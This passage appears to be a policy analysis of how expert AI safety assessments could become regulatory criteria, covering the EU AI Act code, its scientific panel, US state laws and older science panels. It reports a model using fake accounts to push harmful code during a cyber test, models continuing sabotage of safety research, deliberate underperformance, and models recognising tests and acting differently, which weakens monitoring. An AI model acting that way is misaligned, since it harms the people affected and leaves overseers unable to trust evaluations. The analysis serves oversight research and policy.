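The code sets stricter requirements for the quality of tests. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, requirements that cover much of what the 2025 Singapore Consensus found missing from current methods. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about would. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly.

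Some of these requirements include figures. Under the code, a testing period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, and companies must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These details make the results easier to check. But the code doesn't prescribe a particular test, and companies can report their estimate of a risk in words, such as "moderate".

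Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can proceed without them if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It also doesn't need them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. That comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which are subject to the evaluation gap. A model released before the code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

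The code therefore defines properties, gives general rules for measuring them and provides most of a decision rule. The company under assessment sets the threshold.

### What the code cites

The final chapter does not mention the International AI Safety Report, even though Bengio led work on both. It does name one expert document, a report by the RAND research organisation on protecting AI models from theft. Companies must describe how far their security measures align with international standards or "other relevant guidance", and the chapter gives RAND's report as the example of such guidance. This is a weak form of direct citation, because a company can depart from the guidance if its own measures achieve the code's objectives.

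A scientific assessment can still be brought in under the code's more general wording. When companies list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the AI Act's scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The code's example of such an initiative is the international network of AI safety institutes. The AI Office could also endorse the UN panel or the Singapore Consensus without rewriting the code. Companies would then have to consider the endorsed source's findings when identifying risks, but would not have to adopt any threshold it proposed.

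A company might also find the International AI Safety Report through a literature review, one of the methods the code suggests for gathering information. This route gives the report about the same status as any other good publication.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models, require changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

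The code remains voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. A developer that has not signed must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing is not a complete defence.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred tool, to be tried before formal penalties. It says it may use its powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" to an autonomous intrusion days before the powers took effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains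 New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

A consensus text may have most influence in the dialogues between companies and the AI Office. A company must justify its tiers as "appropriate", and the AI Office can reject the justification. To do that fairly, it needs an outside basis for calling a tier too high. If researchers and several competing developers had publicly agreed on a lower tier, the company would have to explain why its model deserved different treatment. No such agreement exists yet, so the AI Office has to rely on its own judgement and on comparisons between companies. If the dialogues stay confidential, outsiders may not learn what level of risk the AI Office accepts.

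The AI Office will also need enough staff to question these justifications. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote the chapter for about five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

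### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act also gives experts a formal role in enforcement. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve for two years and may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

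The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". It can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) give the following procedure:

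1. A majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of the current 60, votes for the alert.
2. The panel sends the AI Office its reasons and the relevant facts.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. It can ask for more information, in which case the alert isn't complete until the panel has provided it.
4. The AI Office decides whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require changes. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
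5. If it acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

None of the international AI assessments has anything like this. The UN panel can publish a warning, but nobody has to respond to it by a deadline. The vote also shows how many experts support the alert, which readers can't tell for any sentence in the Singapore Consensus.

However, an alert requires the AI Office only to make a decision, and the panel cannot order a company to do anything. The test of "concrete, identifiable risk" also has no numerical threshold, so members who accept the same evidence could still disagree about whether to send an alert if they disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

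The panel can also request evidence that companies have not published, a power the UN panel lacks. The expert leading a task can ask for information from a developer if a third of the members support the request. Only the few members working on the task can see the answer. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate and can refuse it, so the experts depend on the regulator they advise.

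The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems. The European Commission mentions no subsequent alert on its page about the panel, which was last updated in November.

Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair of the code's drafting, are all members of the EU panel. They know what the code's wording was meant to achieve, which should help the AI Office apply it. But if the AI Office asks the panel whether the code is strict enough, some members will be judging their own work. Bengio's membership also means that the EU panel is not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel.

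The panel is also supposed to help develop tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks. This task is less dramatic than some of its others but may matter more in the long run. The panel could use it to write evaluation guidelines similar to the IPCC's inventory guidelines, and the AI Office would decide whether companies have to follow them.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and what thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities.

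The clause doesn't name any documents or assign an official to decide which ones count. It also requires a developer to describe its approach rather than adopt the standards. A developer could write that it had considered the Singapore Consensus and decided not to follow it, and still have a good argument that it had complied.

The law becomes stricter once a developer makes a commitment. If a developer's framework commits it to giving AI agents only the permissions they need, the state can seek a penalty if it fails to do so. A company can therefore make a consensus text binding on itself by choosing to adopt it. However, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible.

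New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks. Legislators revised it to resemble the California law, and it appears to contain an equivalent clause on standards and best practices. If so, a consensus text would have about the same standing in both states.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Because the law resembles California's, auditors will probably judge a company mainly against its legal duties and its own framework. Such an audit could catch a company that never ran a test it had promised, but a company whose framework sets a very lenient threshold could still pass every year.

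To judge whether the framework itself was adequate, an auditor would need a standard from outside the company, much as financial auditors use accounting standards. A consensus text could help provide one. Without a shared standard, two audit firms might apply different expectations, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

### Whether the Singapore and UN texts could qualify

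Neither text fits any of these wordings perfectly.

| Wording | Singapore Consensus | UN panel's reports | A company's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" (EU code) | Possibly, for the agent principles | Unlikely | Developers have not accepted the text as best practice |
| "State of the art" (EU code) | Possibly, for its advice on reporting evaluations | Possibly, for its advice on testing whole systems | The text describes problems that researchers have not solved |
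| Information from an endorsed initiative (EU code) | Yes, if the AI Office endorses it | Yes, if the AI Office endorses it | The duty is only to consider the information when identifying risks |
| "International standards" (SB 53) | Unlikely | Unlikely | The text is international but sets no standard |
| "Industry-consensus best practices" (SB 53) | Possibly, for the agent principles | Unlikely | The industry as a whole never agreed to it |

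The ten agent principles have the strongest case for being taken up in law because they draw on what companies already do. A regulator could ask a company why it had not adopted least privilege when several of its competitors had.

The company could answer that the contributors took part as individuals, that the findings are only exploratory and that some of the overlapping sources share an origin. In Europe, it could add that the code's safety chapter covers models, while many of the principles concern systems that other companies build with those models. These objections are weakest for least privilege and strongest for managing groups of agents.

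The UN panel's reports have more political authority but are harder to treat as standards, because the panel is forbidden to prescribe policy. A company accused of breaching a UN standard could reasonably argue that the reports don't prescribe anything to companies. But that argument wouldn't justify ignoring the panel's evidence, for instance that agents had communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate. A developer that ran similar tests without checking for this would struggle to describe its methods as state of the art.

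Companies could also use the texts in their own defence. A developer whose tests missed a danger could cite the 2026 Singapore Consensus on the limits of current tests to argue that nobody could have done better. The EU code partly addresses this argument by requiring a wider safety margin where assessments are uncertain. If the best available tests cannot rule out a danger, the company should be more cautious about releasing the model, though the code does not specify by how much.

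Neither text sets a threshold for "substantially assist," so a court would still have to decide what the phrase means even if it accepted the whole Singapore Consensus as best practice.

Delegated drafting avoids some of these problems, because the drafters can turn a useful passage from any source into an obligation without proving that the source was a standard or that industry had accepted it. They can also add the number that the source lacks. The EU could do this when it reviews the code, which Torchio and Goodger expect by 2027 at the latest. The AI Office could then revive the second draft's proposal for comparable tiers, with its own guidance on the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

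## Why some panels produced criteria and whether AI panels could

Experts on radiation, climate and cancer gave lawmakers a dose limit, a method for counting emissions and a list of hazards, respectively. None of the three international AI assessments has yet given a regulator anything comparable. The table compares these six cases and the EU code of practice, which already has a role in enforcing a law.

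| Body or text | Property | Measurement | Threshold | Who judged acceptable risk | Legal route | Handling of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | National emissions and global warming | Inventory guidelines and GWP values | 1.5°C and 2°C, which governments chose | Governments | Paris Agreement rules that name the 2006 guidelines | Differing views go on record on request |
| UNSCEAR and ICRP (radiation) | Effective dose | Standard models of the body | 1 mSv a year for the public, 20 mSv for workers | ICRP, then each government | IAEA standards, then national laws | Public consultation first; governments can decline a limit |
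| IARC (cancer) | Ability to cause cancer | Graded evidence | One extra cancer in 100,000 people, which California chose | California | Proposition 65 | Other agencies publish rival findings |
| International AI Safety Report | Dangerous abilities and loss of control | Describes tests and how they fail | None | Nobody | None yet | Footnote or appendix on request |
| Singapore Consensus | Dangerous abilities; ten principles for agents | Advice on reporting tests; checks for some principles | No numbers | Nobody | None yet | Not recorded |
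| UN AI panel | Loss of control | Describes what tests should cover | None | Nobody | None yet | No rule |
| EU code of practice | Four systemic risks | General rules for evaluations | Each company's own tiers | Each company, which must justify its choice | AI Act | Consultation on drafts |

### Which differences matter

The older panels studied something stable, whether a dose of radiation, a tonne of gas or a chemical. An AI test score depends on how hard the testers tried and which version of the model they had, and nobody has shown how much harm corresponds to a given score. Similarly, least privilege comes closest to a criterion among the agent principles because an inspector can list an agent's permissions but not its goals.

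Another reason some panels produced criteria is that governments needed them. Governments that had promised to cut emissions needed a way to count those emissions, and California officials had to fill a list that voters had approved. Governments asked the international AI panels for surveys of the evidence, and the panels produced them. Of the AI panels, only the EU's scientific panel has the task of helping to develop evaluation methods.

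In each of the older cases, a government or an expert body also decided how much risk to tolerate. For AI, the companies being assessed mostly decide this themselves.

The ban on prescribing policy doesn't explain much about why some panels produced criteria and others didn't. The IPCC has nearly the same ban as the UN's AI panel, yet countries must use its methods. Scientific certainty doesn't explain much either, since the ICRP set limits at radiation doses whose effects nobody has been able to detect. Close government control of the text also explains little. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while the ICRP is a charity, and both produced criteria. Procedures for dissent seem to matter mainly when someone challenges the result, as farm groups and Monsanto did over glyphosate.

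Age could partly explain why some panels have produced criteria and AI panels haven't. The ICRP dates from 1928, and the first full International AI Safety Report is less than two years old. Three successes also can't show how often a panel with a stable unit and a willing government still fails to produce criteria.

### Should the assessments stay as surveys?

Velasco and colleagues make the best case for leaving the panels as they are. They argue that UNSCEAR has kept its scientific authority for nearly seven decades because it evaluates evidence and leaves standards to others, which has allowed governments to trust it despite geopolitical tensions. A panel that proposed a limit on AI would take sides between governments that want to restrict the technology and those that want to speed it up. The losing side would have a reason to attack the panel's science as well as its advice.

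The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both lack US government support despite their neutrality. That doesn't refute the argument for neutrality, because a panel that prescribed limits might also have lost the support of China or some European governments.

UNSCEAR could keep to surveys, however, because the ICRP turned its findings into limits and the IAEA turned those limits into standards. Velasco and colleagues list UNSCEAR's reliance on other bodies as one of its trade-offs. AI has several equivalents of UNSCEAR but none of the ICRP. The argument Velasco and colleagues make is a good reason for assessors not to set limits, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to set them.

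### Adding a way to form consensus

Bommasani would also leave the International AI Safety Report as a survey, partly because writing it already takes more than 100 people many months. The consensus work would happen at NeurIPS, starting with three cheap pilots:

- A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track for papers would invite surveys of scientists' views, analyses of conflicting evidence, and new methods for reaching agreement.
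- Debates would take up questions on which researchers disagree, with surveys before and after to find out how much agreement there is.

Researchers in language processing ran a survey of this kind on their own field's controversies in 2022, so the idea is not far-fetched.

Bommasani suggests starting with two questions that regulators need answered. The first is which evaluations deserve trust. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", and researchers could agree on which tests qualify and what they cost to run. If no test for biological risks won agreement, that would also be useful to know. The second is which quantities make good thresholds. Training computation is easy to measure but may be a poor indicator of danger, while data on how people use a model are a better indicator but hard to collect. Researchers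 could set out such trade-offs without deciding how heavy a burden developers should bear, which Bommasani leaves to policymakers.

Many AI researchers would reply that their field is too divided for this, since some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and others regard it as a normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. This is convincing for questions such as whether a test is valid, but less so for the chance of a catastrophe. Bommasani acknowledges the related criticism that seeking consensus led the IPCC to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process could produce agreement on other questions but not on the risks a regulator most wants to understand. To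 inform the regulator about those, it would also have to publish the spread of opinion.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that governments vote on the panel's annual report. The paper, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, came out in April 2025, four months before the General Assembly settled the panel's rules. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues chose voting because a report that has to appear every year cannot wait for the unanimity the IPCC seeks.

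An amendment would need two-thirds of the vote, or 27 states if all 40 voted, so one hostile government could not block a finding. But 27 governments could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections, whereas at the IPCC, by Bommasani's account, scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Approving the whole report would also take two-thirds, so 14 states could stop it.

The footnotes are more useful than the rest of the proposal. They would show a regulator whether its own government had objected to a finding, and a developer could not claim a dispute that nobody had recorded.

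Morse and colleagues also wanted a working group on capabilities and risks that could agree on a definition of risk and provide "possible thresholds". Of the proposals for the UN panel, theirs comes closest to recommending that it produce criteria. The General Assembly created no council of states and barred the panel from prescribing policy. The panel could still publish several possible thresholds and leave the choice to governments. It could describe the likely consequences of each threshold, as the IPCC did for 1.5°C and 2°C of warming.

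### Adding a technical arm

Other proposals would have an international body measure AI risks, or at least standardise how others measure them. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a dedicated organisation for this before any of the current panels existed.

For the UN panel, the nearest thing to the IPCC's task force on inventories is a suggestion by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, who also worked on the brief by Velasco and colleagues. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), Fournier-Tombs argues that the panel needs a method it can repeat every year, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether AI policies are reducing risk. The panel could leave the measuring to an existing observatory, such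 as the OECD's or UNESCO's, which would track a fixed set of metrics across many countries. Alternatively, national AI institutes could assess their own countries using common guidance and report the results to the UN, as governments already do for epidemics and nuclear safety. National reporting would cost the UN less, but some countries would report late or do the work badly.

Fournier-Tombs also describes how the UN monitors hunger. Analysts place a country's food insecurity on a five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention. This links a number analysts can calculate to a response in advance, as a decision rule should. But crossing an AI threshold would probably bring restrictions rather than help, so companies and governments would have more reason to report a low figure than they do with hunger.

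These metrics would describe the risk in a country, not the safety of a particular model, so a regulator deciding on a release would need something more like a testing manual. Even so, the comparison with older panels favours this approach over the others, because the AI assessments are weakest on measurement. A manual could begin with the reporting of test results, studies of how much a model helps novices, and inspections of agents' permissions, for which usable methods exist. A chapter on alignment would not yet be reliable enough for a regulator to use.

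### Company influence, speed and weak tests

Sceptics object that companies would shape whatever a stronger panel produced, because companies have the models and most of the data. The terms of one recent review show why they worry. Anthropic published a risk report on its models in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of it for the evaluator METR, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review's publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have appeared.

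Better terms are possible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out two weeks later, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Morse and colleagues suggest comparable rules for a panel. People with current industry ties could not join the main committee, each working group could include at most three such people, and companies would contribute through a separate advisory council. These rules address bias among the experts, but access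 still depends on what companies agree to unless a law requires it.

Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for any panel. Morse and colleagues would have working groups report every six months and publish extra reports when needed. That helps with surveys, but criteria are harder to keep current because a company or regulator may have to revise the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous edition. A legislature could put the property and the decision rule in the law and leave the test in a manual that experts update. It could also make each approval expire after a few months so that developers couldn't keep relying on an old test.

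The most serious objection is that official approval could entrench a bad test. Developers would train their models to pass it, and officials who had relied on it to approve models would be slow to admit that it didn't work. Agreeing on a threshold would not prevent this if the measurement was imprecise. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. But even with deep access to the evidence, METR could say only that it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

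A regulator can reduce the danger by counting the results of a weak test only when they show a problem. If a model tries to deceive its testers, that is good evidence of a problem however flawed the test is, but the developer might get no credit for a clean result.

### Writing a criterion for hidden goals

Suppose a regulator wants to require that a model "does not pursue hidden goals", and has only the consensus documents to draft from.

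The property is already difficult, because the Singapore Consensus leaves open whether current systems have coherent goals. The regulator could treat goals as observable behaviour, as the UN panel does, and prohibit a pattern in which a model repeatedly works towards an outcome that its developer and users did not intend, and conceals this from them.

That definition would miss some of the behaviour the regulator cares about. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. They had left its internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5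 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used false identities to press a real developer into accepting harmful code. The testers had given the model its goal, so a rule against hidden goals might not cover what it did. The regulator would have to add deceptive methods to the definition.

For measurement, the consensus documents describe red-teaming and some early work on models' internal workings, but no standard test for hidden goals. The regulator would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to AISI's own research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so their evidence about GPT-5 was weaker.

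In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 sabotaged the research unprompted, but Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way. AISI called the absence of spontaneous sabotage encouraging but not sufficient, since it had tested a limited number of scenarios and the models might have behaved well because they recognised the test.

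The threshold fails for reasons that a little arithmetic makes clear. "Does not pursue hidden goals" implies a rate of zero, which no finite number of tests can establish. Suppose the regulator accepts a very low rate instead. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it behaves well in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

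*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 clean tests, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 incidents in a million tasks. Testers would need about three million clean tests to lower that limit to one in a million.

Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a cautious regulator excluded those cases, only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would count, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 7 per cent. This is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

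It is unclear how often awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test influenced a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or of whether it made the model look safer. These percentages can't be compared directly with AISI's, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

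cheema's post suggests a more modest property, which is that a model should behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Testers can investigate this by strengthening or suppressing a model's awareness of the test and comparing the results. The threshold would be the largest difference the regulator would accept. But a model that pursued a hidden goal equally often in both conditions would pass, so this could supplement the original criterion and not replace it.

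The consensus documents describe safeguards a company could add after a worrying result. None of them gives regulators a decision rule for what is now the most likely result, in which a model shows no worrying behavior but probably knew it was being tested. Apollo Research could decline to draw a conclusion from such results, but a regulator has to make a decision.

Anthropic's risk report shows how a developer can argue the point without relying on tests alone. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It acknowledges, as one limitation of this argument, that the models may have more evaluation awareness than it believes.

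Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator could accept that the risk was low without accepting the company's reasons. It would then be approving the models because of their limited capabilities, and would have to reconsider its approval for a more capable model even if that model's alignment results were equally good.

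### Using agreement about what tests cannot do

If the experts agree that current tests cannot rule out a behaviour, a regulator can refuse a safety claim that rests on those tests alone, as long as the law requires the developer to show that the model is safe. The regulator doesn't need a threshold, because the developer has no reliable figure to compare with one. Proposition 65 makes a similar demand of businesses that want to sell a product without a warning.

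The agreement that tests have serious limits extends beyond the Singapore Consensus. UK AISI, a government institute, wrote in December that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Reviewers at METR, an outside evaluator, doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in trusting its tests, but it acknowledges the problem of evaluation awareness in its own report. Much of this evidence comes from a single company's models, though, and other developers might argue that theirs are different.

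A stronger reply is that if a claim could be refused just because tests cannot rule out a problem, no product would reach the market. No clinical trial can rule out a very rare side effect, yet regulators approve drugs.

The reply is right about errors that come from having too few tests. A drug company can recruit more patients, which narrows the range of possible side effects by an amount statisticians can calculate. Evaluation awareness causes a different kind of error. A drug's effect on the liver doesn't depend on whether the patient knows about the trial, but an AI model might behave better when it recognises a test, and repeating the test would only repeat the error. A regulator should therefore refuse a claim because the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour, not merely because the number of tests was finite. Developers could then still rely on ordinary tests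 where recognition makes no difference, such as checks on an agent's permissions.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers repeated the scenario from the cybersecurity incident. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A developer could reasonably cite the result as evidence of safety if training explains it, but the result is worth very little if awareness does. A regulator who can't tell which explanation is right has good reason to ask for more evidence.

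A refusal would be easier to defend if the agreement were on record. The Singapore Consensus has no vote, and the court's decision on glyphosate shows how a challenger can exploit disagreement among experts. One of Bommasani's surveys could record the agreement with little effort. Researchers could answer a single question, such as whether any existing test can rule out hidden goals in the most capable models, and the organisers could publish how the answers split, along with the reasons of those who disagreed. They would have to repeat the survey as tests improved, because an outdated answer would be weak grounds for a refusal.

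A regulator that refused a claim could ask for evidence about how the developer trained the model, or for tighter limits on what the model can access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and approvals that developers must renew. The institute notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

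Monitoring also has weaknesses. Developers often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning, and AISI found in December that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A year or two after moving from tests to monitoring, a regulator might need to refuse claims that rest on monitoring alone.

The argument also doesn't establish what a regulator should do with the model after rejecting the developer's evidence. Rejecting the evidence doesn't mean finding the model dangerous, and the regulator could prohibit its release, limit it to certain users, or allow it under conditions. Choosing between these means weighing the harm the model might do against the benefits people would lose without it. A California regulator would not face this choice in this form, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to get a regulator's approval before release.
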